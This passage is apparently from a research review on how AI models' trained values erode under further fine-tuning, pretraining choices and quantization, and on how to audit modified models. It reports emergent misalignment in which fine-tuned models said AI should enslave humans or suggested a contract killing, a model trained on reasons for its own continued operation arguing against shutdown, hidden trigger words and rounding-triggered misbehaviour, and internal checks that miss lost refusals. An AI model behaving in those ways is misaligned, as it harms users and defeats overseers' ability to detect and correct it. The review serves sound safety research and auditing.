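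De la Fuente and Conmy trained both versions further on generic, harmless questions. At intervals they measured how often each version misbehaved in two sets of scenarios, labelled "murder" and "exfiltration". They expressed the damage as a share of the original improvement:

share lost = (rate now − rate after value training) / (rate before value training − rate after value training)

At its worst point, the version trained only on answers had lost 88% of the effect of value training, while the version that had also studied the documents had lost 39%. As a hypothetical example, if value training had cut misbehaviour from 50% to 10%, these losses would raise it to about 45% and 26% respectively.

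Each curve is a single run, and picking the worst of several measurements tends to exaggerate a loss. The gap between 88% and 39% is big enough that the documents probably helped, but another run could give quite different figures. The version with the documents also had more total training on the outlook, so its advantage may not come from the documents' content.

The value training had lowered the model's scores on a test of difficult science questions. Those scores recovered during the same harmless training in which its new outlook disappeared, so someone tracking only the scores would have seen an improvement and missed the loss.

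Qwen3-32B itself wrote the answers to these harmless questions, which seems to conflict with Fraser's finding that training a model on its own answers does little damage. The likely explanation is that Fraser's answers came from the model whose refusals were at stake, while the Qwen answers appear to come from the model before it learned the new outlook. Imitating the Qwen answers would then pull the model back towards its earlier habits.

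Those same answers can protect a model if they are mixed into the value training from the start. Mixing old material into new training is called replay. When de la Fuente and Conmy did this, the model kept both its science scores and its new outlook. When they added the answers only afterwards, the science scores recovered but the outlook eroded.

### Values from the start of pretraining

If values added late in training wear off easily, developers could try to build them in earlier. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* with models of up to 3 billion parameters. They added a short first-person comment to about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging what each document said against a written constitution. Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and some never. All then received the same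 post-training.

Models that had seen the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, while the others favoured learning and creativity. They also made the risky choice less often than models that saw the comments only near the end, by about 19 percentage points in the larger models and 4 in the smaller ones.

Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models did worse on the dilemmas and on questions about the constitution, but those that had seen the comments from the start kept their lead. Seeing the comments from the start did not similarly protect resistance to misuse. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. A request counted as successful if any of five replies complied, so the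 share of individual replies that were harmful was lower.

Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training to the chemistry data largely restored the value scores and brought harmful compliance back to about 2% in every model. Someone fine-tuning a model can take this precaution with little extra work if the original developer has shared the examples.

In a separate test, Minder and colleagues suppressed the pattern of internal activity that supports refusal. Resistance to misuse collapsed in all the models, but those with early values still did better on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues conclude that values are more deeply embedded than refusals. They may be right, but the refusal test required the model to write a reply, while the values test compared the probabilities it gave to printed options. The remaining lead is therefore in judgement and may not extend to conduct.

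Early comments improved the models' choices in the dilemmas only if the post-training answers expressed the same character as the comments.

### Which stage of post-training sets values

Post-training usually includes a supervised stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, before preference training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through both stages. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

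Most of the change in values happened early in the supervised stage. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, became more supportive of immigration. Each model picked up the slant of its data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions rather than to give them opinions.

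Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference training usually changes these positions little, although one method raised support on questions about climate change by 0.27, which is not small compared with the 0.38 above. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style but express much the same values. When they made pairs of answers with opposite views, direct preference optimization, a common method, raised support for immigration by 0.53. Another method, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, still had almost no effect.

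Companies usually fine-tune finished models with supervised training too, so a dataset chosen only for its usefulness could plausibly shift a model's values again. But Bhatia and colleagues started from models with no post-training, which may have been easier to shift than a finished assistant.

### Do reasons last longer than examples?

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) trained models on the reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it. De la Fuente and Conmy describe its main lesson as being that a model that learns the reasons is more likely to behave well in new kinds of situation. They tested this with a deliberately trivial habit, putting the final answer in a box. A small Qwen model trained on boxed answers to mathematics problems boxed only 10% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer also stated the rule that final answers go in a box, the figure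 was 95%.

But an irrelevant sentence in the same place, saying only that the question came from a larger set, raised it to 63%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Some of the benefit of giving reasons may therefore depend little on their content.

A similar effect appeared with concern for animals. Models trained on advice that explained why an animal's suffering mattered expressed more concern in new situations than models trained on the same recommendations with ordinary practical reasons. The effect also appeared with an unwelcome trait, as a model trained on explicit reasons for its own continued operation argued most strongly against being shut down.

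None of these small models went through further training, so the experiments don't show whether teaching a model the reasons for a value makes the value last. The best evidence on that is still the comparison between 88% and 39%, since the more durable model had been trained on documents about its principles. A fairer test would train one model with reasons and another with examples alone, match them on good behaviour and amount of training, and then give both the same unrelated training.

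Reasons can also lower a model's performance. A small Qwen model's scores on difficult science questions fell more when GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons than when Qwen wrote them itself, though GPT-4.1's reasons produced the stronger trait.

### Values that fit together

A set of values may also hold up better if its members support one another. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained 64 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different set of six values drawn from Anthropic's constitution. For each value, they measured the difference in internal activity between answers that follow it and answers that go against it. They called a set coherent if these differences pointed in similar directions, on average, across its 15 pairs of values.

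The researchers then gave the model a scenario that tested one of its values, inserted a reply that violated that value as if the model had given it, and let the conversation continue. Models with more coherent values returned to them more often, with a rank correlation of 0.43, which is moderate and very unlikely to be due to chance. When they measured coherence from written descriptions of the values, the correlation was only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance, so values with similar descriptions do not necessarily support each other inside a model.

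The pressure here came from a conversation, and the weights didn't change. Coherent values might also resist further training, but a model that recovers well from a bad reply could still lose its values after being trained on a few thousand chemistry problems.

### When narrow training changes a model's direction

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. The training data were 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. For example, the model said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a contract killing to a user who was fed up with their husband, according to the group's later account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke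 and colleagues, 2026).

After further training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

Three comparisons help to explain the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so further training on code was not enough to produce the effect. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. This suggests that the misaligned models had learned something from the apparent intention to deceive. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misbehaviour.

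By contrast, the insecure-code models usually continued to refuse openly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent questions. A model that had started to recommend murder could therefore still pass a refusal test.

This looks more like values reversing than wearing away. If the model's aversion to harm had only worn away, there would be no particular reason for it to bring up harm when a user says they are bored. But the reversal was far from complete, since four out of five of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned.

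Other data can have the same effect. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless suggestions for extreme sports has produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues also produced them by training on lists of numbers from a model that had been told to be evil. The lists were full of numbers such as 666, and the misbehaviour was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when asked to write them as code, and some models misbehaved only then. Others can learn to misbehave only after a particular trigger word, so ordinary test questions might not reveal the problem.

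### Why one bad habit spreads

One explanation is that a network learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and further training on bad examples strengthens an unpleasant one. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a misaligned model. Strengthening the feature made the model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, although "persona" is a loose label for a pattern of activity.

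*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second explanation from earlier work, that general bad conduct is easier to learn than narrow bad conduct. A network can fit the insecure code by becoming harmful everywhere or only in code. The narrow solution requires it to distinguish code from other contexts, and training tends to find the simpler solution. This is compatible with both the persona explanation and the pruning finding that misaligned behaviour depends on a small shared set of weights.

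Forgetting, in which the new training wears away the safety training and exposes habits from pretraining, is a weaker candidate. It may make the problem worse, but it can't be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues found some sign of it across hundreds of questions, where the scores of misaligned models had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the same models before any post-training. But that leaves most of the variation unexplained. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a Qwen model that had never had safety training, while the same model trained on secure code stayed far better behaved.

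### Sudden or gradual?

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists six studies of emergent misalignment, three of which describe its onset as abrupt. If those three are right, a model could pass a developer's check during fine-tuning and behave badly a few steps later. The evidence for an abrupt onset depends a good deal on what the researchers measured.

Betley and colleagues saved copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after every ten steps of training, using five random seeds. They measured how often the model gave misaligned answers and how much probability it assigned to misaligned options. The second measure can reveal a change before any answer flips. Models trained on insecure code began to differ from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps. From then on, the probability of misaligned choices rose steadily in the insecure-code models, with no apparent sudden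 break.

Zhang and colleagues compared how misaligned a model became with how well it had learned the harmful data. In most cases, misalignment increased along a smooth logarithmic curve as the loss on the harmful data fell, though with some fluctuation. They also tried different schedules for the training step size, but none let a model learn the harmful data equally well with much less misalignment.

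Claims of a sharp transition come partly from measurements of the weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated a method from earlier work that had reported one. The method trains a small set of extra weights and checks how sharply their path turns at each step *t*:

turn = cosine of the angle between (*v* at *t* − 5) − (*v* at *t*) and (*v* at *t* + 5) − (*v* at *t*)

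Here *v* is the list of extra weights. The result is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. A sudden peak would mean that the weights had abruptly changed direction during training.

Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The weights turned sharply around step 200 of the first round but not in the later rounds, and such turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. So a sharp turn in the weights is poor evidence that a model's values have suddenly changed.

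The way answers are scored can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues counted a coherent answer as misaligned if another model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment. If typical scores fell from 90 to 35, the misalignment rate might barely change, but a further drop to 25 would raise it sharply. On present evidence, misalignment more often builds up gradually than appears suddenly, although all the detailed measurements come from a few models and a handful of test questions.

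After 40 examples of safe financial advice, the misaligned model's bad answers dropped sharply, and a second round of risky advice failed to bring them back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Betley and colleagues cite other work in which a small amount of harmless training substantially reduced misalignment, even when the training was on an unrelated subject. Anyone who relies on such training as a repair should first check that the harmless answers aren't just longer than the harmful ones.

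## Can capability scores or internal measurements show that values are intact?

Neither capability scores nor comparisons of internal activity have so far proved reliable for showing that a modified model's values are intact, although some of the evidence against capability scores is weaker than it looks. Testing values directly takes many questions and careful marking, which makes it tempting to assume that a compressed model's values haven't changed if it still writes and answers well. Researchers have also tried comparing the internal activity of the original and the copy.

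### Good text and fewer refusals

Kadadekar tested the shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format. The six models came from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families and had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Forty of the combinations were GGUF files, at precisions from 16 bits per weight down to 2, and the other 11 were 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. Six of the GGUF files were the baselines, which left 45 builds (individual quantized copies of a model).

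The main quality score, BERTScore, measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Kadadekar called a build a "hidden danger" if this score rose, or fell by no more than 2 percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points.

Nine builds met the definition, and their refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven were AWQ or GPTQ. Most GGUF builds changed much less. For GGUF builds at 4 bits or more, the refusal rate, as scored by an AI judge, never moved by more than 2.7 points.

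The losses of 12 to 68 points come from a keyword search for typical refusal phrases. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a longer account of the same 51 combinations, also gives the AI judge's figures. The table compares the keyword and judge figures, in percentage points, for seven of the nine builds. The other two builds are AWQ and GPTQ copies of Mistral 7B, whose refusals fell by 16 and 12 points by the keyword search.

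| Build | Text quality | Refusals, by keyword | Refusals, by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

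### How much of the loss is real?

A keyword search misses refusals phrased in unusual words. In the GGUF versions of Mistral, it found refusals in 12% to 29% of answers, while the judge found them in 83% to 93%. If compression only changes how a model phrases its refusals, the search will show a drop in refusals that didn't happen. This may explain the result for Llama 3.2 1B at 2 bits, where refusals fell by 57 points when measured by keyword search but by only 2 when measured by the judge.

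Neither GGUF build in the table would count as a hidden danger by the judge's figures, but the other five still lost 22 to 44 points. Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them and changed none of the classifications. This makes an error specific to one judge less likely, but both judges are language models, and no person checked their labels.

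The quality score, BERTScore, has problems too. It rose by more than 8 points in two of the Llama 1B builds, although rounding a model's weights gives it no new knowledge. Banterhearts suggests that these builds wrote longer, more structured answers that happened to resemble the references more closely. A second score, based on shared wording, rose by 26 and 27 points. The rise in BERTScore therefore probably reflected a change in style. A tester who treated any large change, up or down, as a warning would have caught both builds.

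The baselines and the GGUF builds also ran in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in another, so some of the apparent damage could come from the change of program. Running the original models in both programs would have settled this.

The AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B is the best example of a danger that a quality score can hide. Its score barely changed, but refusals fell by 22.7 points under both counting methods. The software problem also applies here, but this result is much harder to dismiss than the 68-point loss.

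Kadadekar also compared every quality measure with every safety measure within each model, making 36 pairs. In all 36, the two measures rose and fell together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others. Chance alone would produce a similar result. If the direction in each of the six models were a coin toss, a pair would show both directions 97% of the time. The result is good evidence that no quality score tracks safety consistently across these models, but not that the two are systematically opposed in any of them.

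A drop in quality scores is still a useful warning. Both 4-bit copies of Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost about 13 points of quality and many of their refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have flagged them. In the UNICOMP models, refusal of plainly harmful requests also mostly declined along with general ability.

### A warning in the wording

Kadadekar noticed that builds with large losses also worded their remaining refusals differently. The commonest opening in Llama 3.2 1B changed from "I can't assist with" to "I can't fulfill that" after GPTQ, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Kadadekar combined four such changes into the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI):

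RTSI = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ + *w*₄*c*₄

The four values of *c* are the changes in the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are distinct, how evenly refusals are spread across openings, and average length. Each is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weights *w* are larger for changes that correlated more strongly with lost refusals.

With a cut-off of 0.10, 23 of the 45 builds fell in a low-risk group, and all nine hidden dangers, plus one near miss, scored above it. But Kadadekar chose the cut-off and the four features using these same builds, so the index may do worse on others. The keyword search may also explain some of the index's success, because a model that rewords its refusals gets a higher index, and the search may miss those refusals and record a loss. The index also requires a batch of answers to harmful requests, and a tester who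 has those can have a judge count the refusals instead.

### Why audits disagree

Kaya's study of matched weight errors included Llama 3.2 3B, the model that gave Kadadekar's most convincing result. In Kadadekar's tests, the AWQ and GPTQ copies had refusal rates more than 20 points below the original's. In Kaya's tests, compliance with disguised harmful requests did not change significantly in the AWQ copy and fell by 5.2 points in the GPTQ copy.

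The two researchers tested different builds with the same names. They used different software to make them, and each build has its own pattern of rounding errors, which Kaya found can determine the direction in which behaviour changes. The same method can also work on one model and break another. Perplexity rose more than 11,000-fold in Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B, while the GPTQ copy of Llama worked normally.

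Kadadekar also used plain harmful requests, which the original Llama nearly always refused, so its refusal rate had almost no room to rise. Kaya's requests were disguised, which left room for change in both directions. Kadadekar's main figures came from keyword matching, while Kaya's came from a judge that read whole replies.

Software might explain part of the gap, but Kaya's results give some reason to doubt that it explains all of it. Switching between two programs changed two unmodified models' compliance by only 2.5 and 0.8 points, which is within the range of chance. But Kadadekar's programs included only one of these two.

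Both studies found little overall change with Q4_K_M, the common 4-bit GGUF format. Kadadekar measured changes of at most 2.7 points using a judge, and Kaya found no significant shift. However, the verdict changed on 16% of prompts for Kaya's Qwen copy and 12% for the Llama copy, with changes in opposite directions nearly cancelling out.

### Equal scores, different answers

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a measure that averages cannot hide behind. Correctness agreement is the share of questions that both the original and the compressed model answer correctly. Suppose each gets 75 of 100 questions right:

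| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 60 | 15 |
| Original wrong | 15 | 10 |

Accuracy is 75% for both, but correctness agreement is only 60%. The share of questions that changed between right and wrong follows from these figures:

share changed = original accuracy + compressed accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

Here the share changed is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1.20 = 0.30. With both accuracies at 75%, correctness agreement could be anywhere from 50% to 75%, and the share changed would fall from 50% to zero as agreement rose.

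In one test, Vicuna 7B and its 6-bit copy both scored 52%, but their correctness agreement was 29.4%. By the formula, about 45% of the answers changed between right and wrong. This change is less worrying because each question had two options and both models did little better than guessing. Random guessing would also produce similar scores with different questions answered correctly.

Rababah and colleagues also count every question outside the agreement as a flip, so they equate their highest agreement, 68.2%, with a flip rate of 31.8%. That flip rate includes questions that both models got wrong. Based on the accuracies they publish for that case, about 15% of answers changed between right and wrong.

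Their comparison may also have a software problem. Llama 3.2 3B's score on science questions fell from 74.1% to 62.8% when the model was stored at 8 bits, then hardly changed down to 4 bits. Other studies find that 8-bit storage does almost no harm, so the original and the copies probably ran under different conditions. The measure is sound, and it would work for refusals if "right" meant declining a harmful request. But a low figure doesn't show which way the answers changed, so a tester needs all four numbers in the table.

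### The refusal direction

Internal measurements might avoid these problems with scoring. The best-known one uses the refusal direction, a pattern of activity inside the model on which refusal largely depends. To find it, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers for each request. They then average the lists for each kind of request and subtract one average from the other.

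To compare the original's direction *a* with the copy's direction *b*, researchers usually calculate a cosine:

cosine = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. Kadadekar found cosines above 0.97 in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, including those that had lost the most refusals.

Three other internal measurements did no better at picking out the bad builds. The first was the change in entropy, or uncertainty, about the first word of the reply. The second was calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The third was the rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. These neurons absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but the ratio was about the same in good and bad builds. Eleven builds are too few to rule out a modest relationship,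 but they are enough to show that a high cosine can accompany a large loss of refusals.

An internal measurement may also stay nearly the same when a model's refusal behavior changes. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a method for repairing refusal in compressed models. In a pruned Llama 2, the refusal directions before and after the repair had a cosine similarity of 0.996, so a tester could not have used that measurement to tell whether the repair had worked.

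### What a cosine leaves out

A cosine ignores how strong the activity is and where the model's threshold for refusing lies. In this invented example, a model refuses any request that scores above 4 along the refusal direction:

| | Harmless request | Harmful request | Refuses the harmful one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| All scores shifted down by 3 | −1 | 3 | No |
| All scores halved | 1 | 3 | No |

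The direction is the same in every row, so the cosine is 1 throughout. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, suggests telling shifting from shrinking by fitting a line:

copy's score = shift + scale × original's score

In simulated data, moving the threshold as a repair recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal shrank relative to the noise.

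A cosine of 0.97 is also a bigger change than it looks. The new direction is about 14 degrees from the old one, so its perpendicular component is about a quarter of the new direction's total length.

Chance affects the figure as well, because the direction is an estimate from a limited set of requests. If researchers split their requests into two halves and estimate the direction from each, the expected cosine within a single model is roughly:

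expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/*κ*), where *κ* = *nρ*²/*d*

Here *n* is the number of requests of each kind, *d* is the number of activations in the list, and *ρ* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of a single activation. For a small Qwen model, with *n* = 256, *d* = 1,536 and *ρ* = 61.3, the result is 0.994. At some other layers it was only 0.98, even without compression.

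Varshney therefore compared the direction in each compressed copy with the original's, and also compared the directions that two halves of the requests gave within the same copy. With 89 requests of each kind, the direction in a simulated 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.965 with the original's. The two halves had an average cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a spread of 0.005. The gap between the two cosines is about three times that spread, so the direction had probably turned slightly. At 8 bits, Varshney detected no change.

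Nobody yet knows whether a turn of that size affects refusals. Varshney collected 45,000 replies but withheld the results because they depended on a keyword search nobody had checked against human judgement. Movement along the direction doesn't reliably show a change in behaviour either, since Kaya found similar movement in copies whose behaviour had not changed.

### Comparing two networks

A useful internal test would need to distinguish builds that write equally well but behave differently, including builds its designers had never seen. It would also need to detect both increases and decreases in refusals, and use text in which the value matters. None of the recent methods has met all these requirements.

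*TopoQuant* (2026) compares which earlier words the attention layers draw on in the original model and in the copy. One measure lists the three words that receive the most attention in each model, then divides the number of words that appear on both lists by the number of different words across the two. If the original attends most to A, B and C and the copy to A, B and D, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. This can locate a change in processing, but the copy might still reach the same decision by drawing on different words.

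Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to compare models feature by feature, but the result depends on what they measure. Duan used one fixed autoencoder for both models and found that many features had changed. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* measured how much of a network's activity an autoencoder failed to reconstruct in two larger Gemma models, and its results were more reassuring. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 0.35% to only 0.38% at 4 bits.

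The two results are compatible because an autoencoder can reconstruct changed activity as accurately as the original activity. Duan's method is therefore better for detecting change, though it has not yet identified which changes affect behavior.

Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, give the clearest example of an internal check failing. They compressed models by replacing each table of weights with a simpler one that kept only its strongest patterns, then asked the models to list the steps of a written procedure. A Mistral 7B copy whose perplexity had risen by only 7% added 1.7 more extraneous steps per question than the original. A pruned copy whose perplexity had risen by 18% added no more than the original. In Qwen3-8B, the same compressed weights did well on a test of fidelity to the original but still produced extraneous steps.

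Their internal check feeds random numbers into parts of the network and compares the outputs, so it cannot test how a model handles instructions. Kennedy and Kennedy propose looking at the weight errors instead. Their screen flags a build if the errors are large enough and also concentrated in a few strong patterns. It classified all six builds correctly, but they had fitted the thresholds to those six, none of which was quantized. Inventing a step is also a failure of reliability more than of values. Still, as in Kaya's finding, the size of the error was a poor guide to behaviour unless its pattern was also considered.

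## How should a modified model be checked, and whose job is it?

Someone has to test the modified model's values directly, by asking it questions and comparing its answers with the original's, because no capability score or internal measurement can yet replace that test. The test takes little time or money, but the law rarely requires it for a compressed copy.

### A paired check

A tester should keep the original model's exact file as a control and run it again alongside the modified copy, because published scores usually come from different software and settings.

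The copy tested should be the exact file users will get, run in the same program with the same standing instructions. A label such as "4-bit" is not enough to identify it. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, found that labels understated the amount of compression by a factor of 3 to 14. Someone can also prepare a model so that rounding triggers bad behaviour, which means a good result for the original does not guarantee good results for its copies.

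Both models then answer the same questions. If a model's answers vary from run to run, the tester should collect several answers to each question but still count each question as one item. Ten answers to one question give less information about a model's values than one answer to each of ten questions.

The tester also needs to measure how many answers change after a modification that shouldn't matter. An 8-bit copy or a second run of the original with new random seeds is often enough for this. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. On a test of 400 questions, that would be 12 to 40 changed verdicts.

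Some of the questions should be harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### A worked example

Kaya's 4-bit Llama is a convenient example, because the test had 400 disguised harmful requests and the verdict changed on 67 of them.

| | Copy complied | Copy did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
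| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 |

A paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the two cells where the models differ. If compression had no overall direction, each of the 67 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test compares the gap between the two counts with the typical gap in that many tosses:

*z* = (54 − 13) / √(54 + 13) = 41 / 8.2 = 5.0

A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about once in 2 million tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The drop of 10.3 percentage points has a 95% interval from 6.4 to 14.1. If the tester had ignored the pairing and treated the results as if they came from two separate sets of questions, the interval would have been 3.5 to 17.0.

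If the 67 changes had split 35 to 32, the test would have found no shift. But 67 is still far more changes than a harmless alteration usually causes, so a tester should also report the total.

A result of "no significant change" doesn't rule out a small loss. With 67 changes, the test detects a shift only when the split reaches about 43 to 24, which is nearly 5 points. Running many tests raises the risk of false alarms, since about one in 20 will look significant by chance even if nothing has changed. The tester should therefore choose the main measure in advance and apply a stricter threshold to the others.

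Because this copy had also started to refuse more harmless requests, its drop in compliance is poor evidence that its values improved.

### What to ask besides harmful requests

Hard dilemmas are the most useful questions for testing moral judgement, and the tester should record the probability of each option as well as the final choice. For stated preferences, the tester should ask each question in several wordings and with the answers in different orders, as in the political test of Gemma and Qwen models.

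Some test questions should call for long, free answers. Ferrara tested six families of models at different precisions and found that they still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests. But when the models were asked for ordinary advice, for example about tenants behind on rent, between 24% and 27% of their answers introduced stereotypes at each level of compression. Ferrara concedes that the measured effect of stronger compression depends on which model judges the answers. The result is therefore better evidence that short tests miss stereotypes than that compression causes them.

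The language of the test questions also matters, because an English-only check can miss most of the damage. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that quantizing Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ lowered its share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 83% to 79% in English, but from 32% to 15% in Arabic.

Behavior in long tasks needs a separate test because small changes add up. Suppose compression adds a 0.5% chance of a bad action at each step. A test of single answers would need thousands of questions to detect that, but over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one extra bad action is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. The tester could give the original and modified models the same simulated jobs, some of which allow a shortcut such as deleting a test that the model's code keeps failing, and count how often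 each model takes it. The tester would need to run each job several times.

A model may also behave well at first but give in when a user keeps objecting. The tester can measure this by repeating the same objection for several turns and noting when the answer changes.

### A study registered in advance

In August 2026 an independent researcher published the full plan for a study of conversational pressure before running it. The study was designed to test whether quantization changes behaviour that might bear on a model's welfare, such as expressing distress or choosing to leave a conversation. The researcher did not claim that the model feels anything.

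The researcher rounded Qwen3-4B's weights to 8, 4 and 3 bits. In 154 scenarios, the model could end the conversation at any point. In another 60, a simulated user rejected its work six times in a row, and a second model scored its frustration from 0 to 10. Each version went through every scenario ten times. The main measure was how often the model left because it refused to go on or showed aversion.

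The plan also required the researcher to leave a copy out of the main results as too damaged if its perplexity was more than 1.5 times the original's or if more than 10% of its replies were degenerate. This rule excluded the 3-bit copy, whose perplexity was 511 compared with 18 for the original. Without the rule, a judge might have mistaken broken text for distress.

The main measure moved by about a point at 8 and 4 bits. The researcher had designed the study to detect shifts of about 13 points, so this result rules out only a large change. But at 4 bits, the usual outcome changed in 32% of scenarios, while ordinary variation between runs would have changed it in about 13%. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

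Frustration rose by 0.9 points at 4 bits in the first study, and by 1.4 points in a second study with new conversations. About half of the second increase was associated with longer and more repetitive replies, and the rest could have been chance. The 4-bit copy's frustration also seemed to vary more from run to run in the first study, but the second did not confirm this.

The second study also gave every copy the same text to read, which separates the effect of rounding the weights from the effect of the copy's own words. The 4-bit copy still shifted internally towards a pattern associated with distress, by about a quarter as much as it had with its own words. This shift was no larger than its shifts in some randomly chosen directions, so it may have had nothing to do with distress.

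One of the project's automatic screens rejected even an unmodified model because it counted repeating a sensible answer to an identical complaint as a fault. The researcher corrected this, then tested the automatic judge on 45 invented conversations with known levels of distress. The judge ranked frustration perfectly, but it gave full marks for steadiness of tone even when the tone had collapsed completely. Anyone who relies on an automatic judge should first test it this way.

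### Preventing the loss

Replaying earlier training data during fine-tuning is a precaution that takes little extra work. Many quantization methods already adjust a model to reduce the error from rounding, and a developer can change what they try to preserve.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, did this with models whose weights and activations they stored at 4 bits. Their method compares the copy with both the finished model and the version from before post-training:

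loss = distance from the finished model − 0.75 × distance from the earlier version

Lowering the loss moves the copy towards the finished model and away from its earlier behaviour. The loss measures distance from that earlier behaviour only on the 500 tokens where the two versions differ most. When Wee and colleagues applied a stronger push to the whole vocabulary, perplexity rose to about 69,000.

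Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 on a safety test before compression, 57.5 after compression with the best ordinary method and 60.1 with the new one. For Qwen2 7B, the new method gained only 0.3 points. Compressing a 7-billion-parameter Llama on one data-centre chip took 26 minutes with the new method, compared with 22 for the ordinary one. The safety test is multiple choice, so it mainly measures knowledge of values. Wee and colleagues tried several settings on the same test, and scores rose and fell by a point or more between neighbouring settings, so part of the gain may come from picking the best setting.

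Al Hakim and colleagues instead scored each weight by estimating how strongly it affected answers about stereotypes and harmful requests, then subtracting its effect on ordinary text. They kept the 60% of weights with the highest scores at 16 bits and compressed the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered safely.

| Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
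|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| AWQ with protected weights | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |

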